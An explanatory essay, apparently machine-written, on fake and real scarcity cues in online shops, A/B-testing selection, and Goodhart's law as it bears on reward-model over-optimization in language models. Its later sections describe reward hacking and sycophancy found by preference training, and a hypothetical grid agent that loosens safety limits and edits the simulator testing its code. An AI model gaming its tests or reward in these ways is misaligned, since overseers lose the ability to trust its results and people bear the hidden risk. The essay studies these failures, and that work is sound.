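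The researchers also tracked 23,665 deals through August 2016 and found a similar relationship. When the bar was ten points higher, about 3% more of the stock went into carts in the next hour. The link was stronger among deals that ended more than 55% claimed, which they take as a sign that fear of missing out adds to the effect when stock runs low. This part is less convincing, because sorting deals by how they ended also picks out those whose sales took off for other reasons.

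The bar influenced shoppers less when the real discount was large, presumably because a bargain already explained why others were buying. The advertised discount, which was nearly twice the real one on average, did not have this effect. Good product ratings strengthened the bar's influence. Cui and colleagues conclude that shoppers were mainly learning whether the deal was good value, not whether the product was well made.

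Other buyers have been less careful. Cui and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Simonsohn and Ariely, in which inexperienced eBay bidders favored auctions that already had many bids. Those auctions had attracted the bids with a low starting price that was no longer available. The Amazon shoppers could see a discount and allow for it, but they could not see who had filled the carts. Shoppers who put something in a cart may also not be glad to own it. *Disclosing Product Availability in Online Retail* found that showing shoppers low stock raised the rate of returns as well as sales.

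## What happens when shops test and invent scarcity cues?

The researchers who filled carts on Amazon changed one number on a page, and that changed what other people bought. An online shop can change anything on its own pages, and it usually decides which changes to keep by running A/B tests. Software sends each visitor at random to the existing page (A) or an altered one (B), and the shop compares a result such as revenue per visitor. Since chance decides who sees which page, a big enough difference must come from the alteration. The shop keeps the page that does better and uses it as page A in the next test.

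Shops search for effective scarcity cues by testing them, as food companies do with recipes, but testing cues is much cheaper. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that large companies run tens of thousands of A/B tests a year. Optimizely, which sells testing software, reports that the median company runs 34 a year and that about 12% of tests produce a winner.

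Some developers now test shop changes on simulated customers instead of real ones. *TwinStore* (2026) describes a 16-second test of three versions of a shop, with 1,000 simulated shoppers in each. Moving a brand of iced tea to eye level nearly tripled its sales, and a 30% discount raised them by half. But revenue was $7.37 per visitor in all three versions, so the extra tea either replaced other purchases or was too cheap to affect the total. A shop that judged the changes by tea sales would have kept both, even though neither raised revenue.

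Small tests also exaggerate the gains they detect. Suppose 3% of visitors buy something, and a shop shows its old page and a new one to 20,000 people each. By the usual standard of significance, sales from the two pages must differ by about 11% before the shop can rule out luck. If the new page really raises sales by 3%, the test will usually miss it. When the new page does win by this standard, its measured gain will be at least about 11%, nearly four times the true one. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Kohavi and colleagues tested the claim that rounded buttons attract more clicks, using samples large enough to detect small effects, and found that the shape made little or no difference.

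One shop's success with a countdown timer is therefore weak evidence that timers work. An average over many tests, including failed ones, is much better evidence.

### Qubit's 6,700 tests

Qubit, a company that sold software for personalizing shopping sites, published such an average in 2017. Convert's *Meta-Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments* names the report as *What works in e-commerce*, by Will Browne and Mike Swarbrick Jones. It pooled 6,700 A/B tests and sorted the changes into 29 kinds. These are some of the average effects on revenue per visitor, as Fomo's *Social Proof Research* and VentureBeat's *Analysis of 2 billion user stories explains how to compete with Amazon* (2017) give them:

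| Change to the site | Revenue per visitor |
|---|---|
| Messages that stock is low | +2.9% |
| Messages about what other shoppers are doing | +2.3% |
| Countdown timers | +1.5% |
| Winning back people who abandon a purchase | +1.1% |
| Product recommendations | +0.4% |
| Page redesigns | +0.2% |
| Changes to buttons | −0.2% |

The top three are all messages that a shop can add without improving its products, prices or delivery. Free shipping, a real benefit to customers, was among the 29 kinds but didn't make the top five.

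The gains are small. If 1,000 visitors normally make 30 purchases, 2.9% more revenue is less than one extra purchase of average size. MediaPost's *Ecommerce leaving billions of dollars unclaimed* reports that nearly half of the consumers in Qubit's survey said other shoppers don't influence their decisions, yet messages about other shoppers came second in Qubit's tests. These results can both be true, because revenue could rise 2.3% even if nearly every visitor ignored the messages.

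Qubit sold tools for showing these messages, so it had an interest in the results. It asked the accounting firm PwC to check its data and methods, which makes errors in them less likely. But the shops that tested stock messages were probably the ones that expected them to work, so a typical shop might gain less. VentureBeat also suggests that the gains compound. If they did, all three messages together would add 6.8%, but a timer may have little further effect on a shopper already hurried by "2 left."

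Lower prices can have a larger effect than any message. *An Empirical Meta-analysis of E-commerce A/B Testing Practices*, an academic study of 2,732 tests at 252 companies, found some of the largest effects for price promotions. But a discount costs the shop money on every sale, including sales to people who would have paid full price, while showing "2 left" costs almost nothing.

### Why testing favours false messages

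An A/B test measures what a message does to sales. Whether the message is true affects the result only if shoppers can tell.

Suppose a shop sells equal amounts of 1,000 products, 100 of which are running out, and the words "only a few left" raise a product's sales by 5%. Labelling only those 100 raises total sales by 0.5%, while labelling all 1,000 raises them by 5%, provided that shoppers believe the message just as much and don't merely switch from one product to another. A message on every product carries no information, but a visitor who looks at two or three pages can't tell that every product has it. So if the shop tests honest labelling against dishonest labelling for a fortnight, it will probably sell more with the dishonest labels.

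*These Deals Won't Last!* (2022) tracked the badges that shopping platforms attach to products. Most badges soon disappeared, but the researchers were surprised to find that those indicating scarcity or urgency were permanent.

### How shops make up the numbers

Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, looked for manipulative messages on 11,286 English-language shopping sites. They built a program that acted like a customer. It found product pages, chose a size or colour, put the product in the cart and went to the checkout. Along the way, it saved about 13 million pieces of text from 53,180 product pages. Other software grouped similar pieces so that the researchers could read them by group. The program then revisited the relevant sites every four hours for five days so that the researchers could find out which messages were false.

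| Message | Found | Shown to be deceptive | How the deceptive ones worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown timer | 393 | 157 | The timer restarted, or ran out while the offer stayed open |
| Low stock | 632 | 17 | The number fell on a fixed schedule, or was random |
| Other shoppers' activity | 313 | 29 | Mostly random numbers, or old notices fixed in the page's code |

Some of the 632 low-stock messages were accurate, but 17 is probably far too low a count of the false ones. The researchers set aside every site whose stock number stayed the same between visits, so they would have missed a shop that permanently displayed "2 left". Timers are much easier to check because anyone can wait for zero and see what happens, although the researchers would also have missed a false timer set for more than five days. The gap between the 40% of timers and 3% of stock messages found to be false may therefore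 reflect how easy each is to check more than how honest shops are about it.

Other messages misled people without using a made-up number. One shop told visitors "You just missed it" about every sold-out product, even if it had sold out days before. Of 47 messages saying that a product was in high demand, 38 appeared regardless of the product.

Many shops got these messages from other companies. Eight of the 17 with false stock counts used ready-made add-ons. Mathur and colleagues also traced the messages about other shoppers to 22 outside suppliers, whose code was on 1,066 of the sites. Qubit's code was on 25 sites and Fomo's was on 91. More than half of the suppliers, including Qubit, also offered timers or stock messages. Most suppliers didn't advertise deception, and a site with their code doesn't necessarily show false messages. But a plugin called Boost had a web page titled "Fake it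 till you make it", and another supplier promised that its plugin would "create fake orders of the selected products". Shopify, which hosts many small shops, temporarily removed the most popular supplier's plugin because it let sellers enter invented sales.

These add-ons let a small shop use the results of a search it couldn't have run itself. A shop with a few thousand visitors a month couldn't detect a 2.9% gain in any reasonable time, but installing a message that others have tested takes minutes.

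Even true messages about other buyers can cause herding, which makes sales a poor guide to quality. A phone-case seller quoted by Fomo praised its notifications, reporting "streaks of the same case selling multiple times in a row" after installing them. This suggests that some buyers were copying whoever happened to order first.

The crawl used a list of shops from August 2018, so the shares may have changed since. Regulators had begun to act before then. *Disclosing Product Availability in Online Retail* mentions that in 2015 a German watchdog sought an injunction against the fashion retailer Zalando for misstating how many items were left, and that in 2017 Britain's competition authority began investigating hotel booking sites, partly over their claims about remaining rooms.

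### What buyers send back

Returns, unlike sales, give some indication of whether a hurried purchase was a mistake. The same study of product availability used a year of records from a retailer that sells branded goods at deep discounts for a few days at a time. Its site shows how many units are left only once a product is down to five, and the number is accurate.

Products that reach five units tend to be popular ones, so the researchers couldn't simply compare them with the rest. They built 8,691 pairs of products from the same sale and category, with similar prices and similar sales up to that point. One product in each pair showed the message and the other didn't, mainly because the retailer had started with fewer units of it. The message raised hourly sales by 13.6% and hourly returns by 42.6%. Applied to the averages from before the message appeared, those percentages give:

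| Units per 1,000 hours on sale | Without the message | With the message |
|---|---|---|
| Sold | 124.6 | 141.5 |
| Returned | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Kept | 119.9 | 134.8 |

The seller gains because the message brought in about 17 extra sales and only two extra returns, so net sales rose by 12.5%. Returns rose by a much larger percentage than sales, but from a tiny base. At this retailer, a return wipes out the profit on one sale. It would have to cost more than eight times that profit before the message lost money.

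The results were worse for buyers. The retailer had two more returns for every 17 extra sales, or 12%, compared with about 4% of sales before. Some of those returns may have come from people who would have bought the product anyway but chose carelessly in a hurry. In a separate analysis of individual purchases, the chance that a buyer would return a product rose by 17.0%, from 3.5% to about 4.1%. Buyers also chose products that cost 3.8% more, relative to what they usually paid.

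The buyers who kept their 15 extra products may not have been pleased with them, though. Sending something back cost a flat €6.95, and the average product in the comparison cost about €29. Someone who half regretted a €29 shirt might well keep it rather than give up a quarter of the money. But the stock really was running out, and some people must have been glad the message stopped them from missing something they wanted. Returns show that the message led to some poor purchases, but not how many.

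The message didn't always increase net sales. In 1,669 pairs, the product with the message sold out, and the one without it either sold out too or sold as many units as its partner had left. In these pairs, the message had no clear effect on hourly sales, but returns rose and net sales fell. The researchers therefore trained a machine-learning model to decide which products should show the message, and estimated that using it would raise net sales by another 0.44%. Because the model optimized for net sales, it would avoid some purchases that people regret, but only where regret led to returns that cost the seller money.

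The comparison wasn't randomized, and goods in a flash sale don't come back into stock, so shoppers have more reason than usual to hurry. The researchers expect smaller effects at ordinary shops.

### Helping people choose instead

NYU Stern's *Only One Left at this Price!* describes an experiment in which Anindya Ghose and three colleagues tested whether a shop needs to pressure its customers. They worked with one of Asia's largest fashion retailers and randomly assigned messages to nearly 6,000 customers who opened a particular product page. Some saw pressure messages, such as "Only x products left". Others saw messages meant to help them choose well, such as "Check out the perfect size for you".

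Messages that pressured buyers led to slightly higher sales than helpful messages did. But buyers returned many of the products sold under pressure and few of the others. After subtracting returns, the two kinds of message did equally well.

The experiment had so few customers that it could easily have missed a difference of several percent, so it is safer to conclude only that helpful messages weren't clearly worse for the shop. Even so, a shop that compares messages by same-day sales will choose pressure, while one that waits for the returns has no clear financial reason to prefer it, and helpful messages leave fewer customers with clothes they don't want. Ghose and colleagues make the same argument to marketers, warning that pressure may be "tempting" because it raises short-term sales.

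### Shoppers who recognize the tactic

Time limits often don't make offers more attractive online, although they have done so in physical shops, newspaper inserts and paper coupons. This finding comes from *Examining the Efficacy of Time Scarcity Marketing Promotions in Online Retail* (Hmurovic, Lamberton and Goldsmith, 2023), which combined earlier results with new experiments on offers such as "40% off for a limited time".

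Their explanation is that a time limit on a website makes people more aware that the retailer is trying to persuade them, an awareness marketing researchers call persuasion knowledge. Lamberton gives another reason in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Online Shoppers Aren't Falling for Exploding Deals*. A customer who dislikes what a physical shop is doing has to drive somewhere else, whereas an online shopper can easily look at another site.

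Time limits did better when the shop gave a reason outside its control, such as the customer's birthday or a change of season. Such reasons helped more often when little time remained, though still not reliably. The birthday is real, but the shop still chooses to end the discount with it. A shop that tests different explanations for its deadlines could therefore find one that people trust more without making the deadline more necessary.

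In the interview *The Decline of Limited-Time Offer Effectiveness*, Ubal and Canayaz said that the gains they did find were mainly in actions that take almost no effort, such as opening an email or clicking on a Facebook advertisement. This fits with Qubit's small average gain from timers. A marketing team that judged a time limit by clicks could therefore think it was working when it sold nothing extra.

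Scarcity cues can send customers to a competitor. *Beyond the Shelf* reports four experiments that compared cues about the product's supply, other shoppers and time. All three kinds of cue made the product seem scarcer, but those about other shoppers and time also made the shop's information seem less believable and shopping there less convenient, and people became more inclined to look for the same product elsewhere. In the last experiment, a time limit on holding an item in the cart made people more likely to choose a rival shop that offered the same product at the same price. Supply cues didn't have this drawback.

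Mathur and colleagues found that 40% of the timers they checked were misleading, so people have good reason to be suspicious of timers. A stock count is harder to disprove, which may be why stock messages did best in Qubit's tests. If so, shops that keep whichever message sells most will move towards claims that are hard to check.

### Which effects are large, and which last?

The 13.6% gain at the flash-sale retailer is for the product that carries the message, during the hours when its stock is low, while the 2.9% gain in Qubit's tests is for everything that visitors spend. As with the iced tea, a message can greatly increase sales of one product while adding little to the shop's revenue, because few products carry it or because people buy that product instead of another.

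The way researchers measure a cue can also make it look stronger than it is. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) tested an AI agent that shops on a person's behalf and measured how large a price difference each cue could outweigh. The agent preferred the product marked as scarce when two products cost the same, but the mark was worth only about 1.6% of the price, compared with 21.4% for the strongest claim about other buyers. The study tested only one wording for scarcity, and people may respond differently. Still, many laboratory studies of people also compare products that differ only in the cue, so even a weak one can decide the choice.

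Some of the effect wears off within hours. At the flash-sale retailer, sales rose by about 33% in the first hour after the message appeared, but by about 13% from the fifth hour onwards. That may be because the keenest shoppers bought immediately.

The evidence on whether people stop responding to scarcity cues over months or years is indirect. Ubal and Canayaz's title refers to a decline, but the research they describe compares online offers with offline ones, which differ in more than how often people have seen them. A proper test would follow the same shoppers from their first countdown timer to their fiftieth. Timers seem likely to become less effective with experience, given how readily people now recognize them, but this is less certain for true stock messages.

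A shop is unlikely to learn from its own tests that fake scarcity cues erode customers' trust. A two-week test records the extra sales from a timer, but not the loss of customers who leave a year later because they no longer believe the site. Other shops also bear part of the damage, because someone who has watched one site's timer restart will be slower to believe the next site's timer, even if it is genuine.

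## Why does a wider search break a judgment that worked before?

If two snack companies use the same tasters, the one that tries more recipes can end up with the worse snack, even if the tasters are equally careful for both. Whether this happens depends on how many recipes the tasters judge and what kind of mistakes they make. Simple arithmetic can show both effects.

### A noisy taster

Let the *worth* of a recipe be how good it really is for the people who eat it. Suppose worth follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about 2% of recipes are worth more than 2. A taster gives each recipe a score equal to its worth plus a random error. Her errors follow the same bell curve and have nothing to do with worth. The company has her score N recipes and sells the top scorer, which is best-of-N applied to snacks. The averages are:

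| Recipes tried | Winner's score | Winner's worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

The winner is worth only half its score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule, which for a bell-shaped worth and error that both average zero is

expected worth = score × variance of worth / (variance of worth + variance of error)

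Here the two variances are equal, so the fraction is a half. If the errors had four times the variance of worth, it would be a fifth. This is the winner's curse, which also exaggerates the gains from small A/B tests. But the company is still right to search, because trying more recipes gives it a better one on average.

### A taster with a blind spot

Now suppose the company hires someone far more accurate. For 999 recipes in 1,000, her score equals the recipe's worth. The remaining recipe tastes wonderful but harms the people who eat it. She scores it 5, but it is worth −3.

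| Recipes tried | Winner's score | Winner's worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 10 | 1.57 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 2.75 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 4.35 | −0.70 |
| 10,000 | 5.00 | −2.98 |

The taster is equally accurate in every row. The chance that the recipes include a harmful one rises from 1% with ten recipes to 63% with 1,000, and a harmful recipe will almost certainly win if it is included. Within the range a company could realistically taste, average worth peaks at 2.01 with around 70 recipes. Beyond roughly 700, the company would do better to pick at random. (Worth at 10,000 is −2.98 rather than −3 because an ordinary recipe occasionally scores above 5.) Researchers call this *over-optimization*, the stage at which further gains on a proxy lower the thing it stood for.

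The noisy taster is safer to search with than the taster with the blind spot, because the noisy taster's mistakes never make a wide search worse than a narrow one. An ordinary accuracy test would still strongly favour the taster with the blind spot. Given two random recipes, she picks the better one about 99.8% of the time, compared with 75% for the noisy taster. Her scores correlate with worth at 0.97, compared with 0.71. If the company checked her on 100 random pairs, there would be an 82% chance that no harmful recipe came up.

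### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who warned in 1975 that statistical patterns often break down when policymakers rely on them to steer the economy. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this can happen.

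The noisy taster is an example of *regressional* Goodhart. A recipe gets the top score partly because it is good and partly because of lucky errors, so it tends to disappoint. Manheim and Garrabrant note that no imperfect measure can avoid this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind of Goodhart to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount. For the noisy taster, that means halving every score. The company then has more accurate expectations, but it still picks the same recipe because halving doesn't change the ranking.

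The blind spot leads to *extremal* Goodhart, in which score and worth rise together over the ordinary range but diverge near the top. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can arise. Someone may have learned the relationship from too few cases to see where it bends, or the relationship itself may be different at the extremes, as with a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. According to *Embedded Agency*, this kind of Goodhart is harder to anticipate because the change is sharp. Someone who had tried 100 recipes and liked the results would have little reason to expect trouble at 1,000.

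*Causal* Goodhart happens when someone changes the measure directly instead of using it to select. A "2 left" label is informative when other buyers have taken the rest, but a shop can print the same label beside a full shelf. Similarly, a flavouring could add two points to every score from the noisy taster without increasing any recipe's worth.

Acting on people can also change what they want. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) simulated a recommendation system whose user gradually comes to want more of whatever it has shown. The study tried 100,000 settings of the system and scored each with a test that underestimated this change. Test scores correlated with real satisfaction at 0.8. But the setting with the best test score, 61,099, gave real satisfaction of only 986, while the best available setting would have given 56,539.

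*Adversarial* Goodhart requires someone else with goals of their own. Suppose outside suppliers submit the recipes, learn which ones the taster overrates, and submit more of those, until one recipe in ten is harmful instead of one in 1,000. For a company that tries only ten recipes, the average worth of the result then falls from 1.49 to −1.42. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras.

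### Blind search and adaptive sellers

A blind search finds harmful recipes at a fixed rate. If one in 1,000 is harmful, the danger becomes serious as the number of tries approaches 1,000, so a cautious company can protect itself by trying fewer. This doesn't work against a seller who adapts, because the seller can make harmful options as common as necessary. Comparing only three websites does little to protect a shopper if the sellers have added the same countdown timer to all three.

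Real searches are often somewhere in between. The scientists who make forty variations on each round's winners aren't trying to fool anyone. But if a recipe wins because of a blind spot, many of its variations will share the feature that fooled the tasters, so the rate of harmful recipes rises from round to round.

Language models show the same contrast. Best-of-N doesn't change the model, so a misleading kind of answer stays as rare as it was. With reinforcement learning, a kind of answer that the reward model wrongly scored highly becomes more common in the next batch. Wang and colleagues describe how this training moves a model towards kinds of answers that were scarce in the reward model's own training data, where its scores are least reliable. Sycophancy is one behavior that such a search can find. Wang and colleagues add that updating the reward model doesn't always help, because the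 two models can adapt to each other and end up with the same blind spot.

### Why rare, large errors matter most

The two tasters differ in how large their biggest errors are and in which recipes get them. If the noisy taster gives a recipe a score of 10, the most likely explanation is that its worth is 5 and her error is 5. An average recipe with an error of 10 is about 70 billion times less likely, because a bell curve makes one deviation of 10 far rarer than two of 5. A high score from her is therefore always some evidence that the recipe is good.

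In other distributions, an error twice as large is only, say, eight times rarer. An enormous score then almost certainly comes from an enormous error on an unremarkable recipe. Statisticians call these distributions *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results for errors that are independent of worth. If the error has sufficiently light tails and worth has no upper limit, the average worth of the options that pass a score threshold rises without limit as the threshold rises. If the error's tails are heavy, and sufficiently heavier than those of worth, that average eventually falls back to what it would be without any search.

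El-Mhamdi and Hoang reached similar results for worth limited to between 0 and 1. Worth rises at first, then levels off if larger errors become exponentially rarer, but falls back to where it started if errors follow a heavy-tailed power law. Their rule of thumb for power-law errors is alarming if it carries over to real measures. When a measure has a correlation of 0.99 with worth, choosing more selectively than the top 14% can already be counterproductive, and choosing the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

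Heavy tails can therefore waste a search, but as long as the errors are independent of worth, they can't make the winner worse than a random pick, because a better recipe always has at least as good a chance of winning as a worse one. A search does real harm only when the big errors fall on bad options. The taster with the blind spot never makes an error larger than 8 points, so her errors don't have heavy tails, but they cause harm because the recipe she overrates by 8 points is also one of the worst. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that selecting for the highest scores can make worth fall without limit. In their worst case, the errors average zero at every level of worth but have heavier tails for worse options. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also drops the assumption of independence.

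Independence seems especially doubtful for food and sales pages, because what raises the score also lowers the worth. The features that make a cheese puff quick to finish also make it easy to overeat. A false "2 left" notice is most useful to a shop whose shoes wouldn't sell without it.

A divergence budget also protects less well when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose a language model gives one answer in a million that gets an absurdly high score of 10,000, and training makes such answers a thousand times more common. The average score rises by about 10. The model still answers as before 99.9% of the time, so the KL divergence is only about 0.006, compared with 0.69 for a model that drops half of its former answers. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed errors, a model can reach any average score this way while its divergence shrinks towards zero and its answers become no more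 useful.

To see whether real reward models have this weakness, Kwa and colleagues used two of them to score 30,000 random strings, and one of them to score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for one model on random strings. A targeted search for strings with extreme scores reached only 2.24, against an average of 0.33. These results are fairly good evidence against absurd scores such as 10,000. But they are not evidence about blind spots like the taster's, and Kwa and colleagues think that independence probably fails in practice.

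### Curves measured in language models

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, made the first careful measurements of over-optimization in language models in 2022. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons between answers, and they trained smaller reward models on these labels. They then searched for answers that the smaller models scored highly and checked them with the large one. As they searched further, the large model's scores for these answers rose and then fell.

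They measured the extent of the search by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-N, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.4 for ten answers, 3.6 for 100 and 8.2 for 10,000. The curves that fitted best were

gain from best-of-N = *d*(α − β*d*)

gain from reinforcement learning = *d*(α − β log *d*)

where α and β are constants that depend on the small reward model. The best-of-N curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, which means four times the divergence. If the peak came at 100 answers, the gain would vanish only at about five million. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with a run of up to 60,000.

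This decline is much gentler than the one in the blind-spot table, where the whole gain disappears between 100 and 1,000 recipes. The small reward models apparently had many modest weaknesses rather than a single disastrous one. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, reasoning that bell-shaped, independent errors could have slowed the gains but not reversed them. They didn't expect adversarial effects, because their models couldn't deliberately manipulate a reward model.

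Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher peaks, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. Larger language models didn't over-optimize more than smaller ones. Penalizing divergence during reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the answers at any given distance. The researchers warn that these results could depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

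These experiments used a large reward model in place of people, so they measure only how far a small reward model departs from the judgments it learned from. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out any gap between those judgments and what is good for people. With real users, welfare could peak earlier.

### Does worth turn only once?

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) proves that, for best-of-N and similar methods, average worth changes direction at most once as N grows. If it falls from the start, it may later rise. If it rises and then falls, it will not recover, so there is a single best N, which a developer can find by measuring the true worth of a sample of answers.

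Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem too broadly, for any bounded measure of worth. It does hold if worth changes direction at most once as scores rise. The taster with the blind spot doesn't quite meet this condition, because about one ordinary recipe in 3.5 million scores above 5 and so beats the harmful ones. With ten million recipes, the winner's average worth would recover to about 4.8. A recovery can also come much sooner. If one recipe in 1,000 gets eight undeserved points, whatever its worth, the winner's average worth is 2.27 with 100 recipes, 0.89 with 3,000 and 1.50 with 10,000. Worth recovers because 10,000 recipes include about ten overrated ones, and the taster picks the best of those. El-Mhamdi and Hoang saw a similar rise, fall and rise in one of their numerical calculations, though they caution that the computation may be unreliable.

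Khalaf and colleagues found that a reward model's errors can matter even when they affect only a small share of answers. When they made a reward model wrong about only the top 5% of answers, carefully tuning the search gave about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-N in searches of around 50 answers or more.

### How far to search with limited data

The most useful recent result connects the safe extent of a search to the amount of human feedback behind it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, consider a reward model trained on M comparisons and a language model with a divergence budget of K. If the worth of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average gain can be no more than

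σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2*p*M))

where *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. Leaving out the constants, the gain grows as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

The best of *n* draws from a bell curve lies at most about √(2 log *n*) standard deviations above the average. Both limits follow from this fact, which also governs the tasters' tables. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2*p*M are relevant to the request, and even a perfect analysis of the data can only pick out the best of those. A divergence budget of K allows a search about as selective as picking the best of e^K answers. The developer can gain no more than the lower of the two limits.

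The developer should therefore set the budget K at about log(*p*M). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while a larger one takes the search beyond what the comparisons can support, and the extra score comes from the reward model's mistakes. For best-of-N, K is roughly log N − 1, so the number of answers searched, N, should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons, M.

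But the returns diminish quickly. If *p* stays the same and isn't tiny, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the square root of log M from 2.63 to 3.72, so a thousand times as much feedback gives about 41% more gain. Doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

The law is also a less precise guide to setting N than it looks. Aouad and colleagues show that a developer can come close to the upper bound, but their construction uses log(*p*√M) where the bound has log(*p*M). With 300,000 comparisons and *p* equal to 1, the recommended N could therefore be anywhere from about 1,500 to 800,000, and in practice *p* is unknown. The formula also describes the most that a search can gain, which levels off once K is large enough. How steeply worth falls after that depends on the errors, as it does for the two tasters.

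To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people and trained much smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each, they found the best result from any N up to 8,192. With the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. But log M without the square root explained 99.0%, and it did very slightly better than the square root of log M when noise was added to the labels. The square root's advantage was clearer with the two larger reward models. The evidence is therefore strong that extra comparisons bring sharply diminishing returns, but weaker for the exact formula. Nobody has yet tested the law with human judgments.

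### When the range of possible outcomes is vast

A snack company can make only so many recipes, but a very capable AI system might be able to bring about an enormous range of outcomes, including many that nobody has seen or judged. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that such a system will tend to produce catastrophic results when it pursues a fixed goal defined by outcomes, unless its designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what people want.

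A robot that moves at random will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe. A superintelligent robot that pursues a randomly chosen goal will rearrange the world to suit that goal, which is unlikely to be good for people. The danger comes from the robot's competence. Similarly, a company that picked recipes at random would almost never sell the harmful one, but a company that could search all possible recipes would be sure to find it.

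In a simplified version of their model, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. A share *s* of outcomes is safe, and any particular outcome has a probability *a* of being attainable in the world as it turns out to be. If the designer wants the system to end up with a safe outcome with probability *v*, the goal must contain at least this many bits of information about the designer's preferences:

(1/*a*) × [*v* log₂(*v*/*s*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *s*))]

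The bracketed term is roughly what it takes to specify one safe outcome. That outcome will probably be unattainable, so the goal must also cover many alternatives, which is why the designer has to multiply the term by 1/*a*.

The result depends heavily on the numbers. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and the designer wants 90% safety, they must supply 8.5 million bits, or about a megabyte, which is easy. Marklund and colleagues reach a very different conclusion in their example of a coding agent that maintains a company's software. They suggest that describing a single outcome, as a full record of everything the agent will observe, might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of these descriptions. The conclusion that safe goals are impractical depends on these guesses as much as on the theorem.

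The most questionable assumption is that learning the worth of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Both people and reward models generalize from one outcome to similar ones. Someone who dislikes one blackout knows she will dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues partly address this by grouping outcomes into categories of equally good outcomes. They argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes are likely to be attainable or unattainable together, so a category is no easier to reach than one of its members.

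That seems wrong for many ordinary goals. An agent that runs a power grid may be unable to produce one exact sequence of log entries, but it can produce many others in which the power stays on. If the designer cares only about the power, the category is almost always attainable, and the multiplier 1/*a* shrinks to about one.

The best reply is that broad categories can hide harm. In another of the paper's examples, an agent must reduce the number of outages on a grid, most of which happen because safety sensors shut equipment down. The agent loosens the safety limits and alters the simulator that tests its code, so outages fall while the risk of a major blackout rises. The category "the power stays on" includes this outcome as well as the good ones. A designer can exclude it by dividing the category more finely, but that requires more information, and the designer may not think of the agent's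 next trick. How much information a safe goal requires therefore depends on how fine the categories have to be, which the theorem can't determine.

Marklund and colleagues also assume that what people value is independent of what the environment makes attainable. Their follow-up paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), gives reasons to doubt this. People want oxygen and live where there is plenty of it, because they evolved there, and they have spent thousands of years arranging the world to suit themselves. An agent could learn something about human preferences by observing how people have arranged their surroundings. But people also have a lot to lose if an agent undoes this fit between them and their surroundings. The follow-up paper measures catastrophe by how much of the fit an agent undoes, on a scale from the value people would have had without the agent down to the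 value of a world unrelated to their preferences. By that standard, a robot that knocks over a vase does harm, but nothing close to a catastrophe.

The conclusion also depends on the agent knowing its environment thoroughly and pursuing its goal without restraint. Marklund and colleagues prove that with the right amount of restraint, pursuing even a goal that contains very little information can give better results than acting at random. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The company that does best by stopping at about 70 recipes is a small example. They leave open whether their conclusion applies to AI models that stop learning before release, because such models aren't explicitly maximizing anything when people use them.

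Finally, the designer in the theorem has to fix the goal in advance. Marklund and colleagues point out that a designer who can watch the agent and correct its goal needs to supply much less information at the start. How much this helps depends on whether the harm shows up in time. Engineers would notice a blackout within seconds, but a snack that makes people gain weight over ten years could win many tastings before anyone saw a reason to change the test.

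## What do food and scarcity cues predict about preference-trained models?

A company that picks cheese puffs by sales and a developer who trains a language model on people's preferences are running the same kind of search. What happened with the puffs may therefore suggest what to look for in the models. The parts correspond like this:

| | Food companies and shops | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
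| What the search selects | A product or a sales page | An answer |
| Who judges it | Buyers | Raters |
| The proxy | Sales | The reward model's score |
| What the search covers | Possible recipes and page designs | Possible answers |
| A check on welfare | Health, or returned goods | Whether the answer really helped the user |

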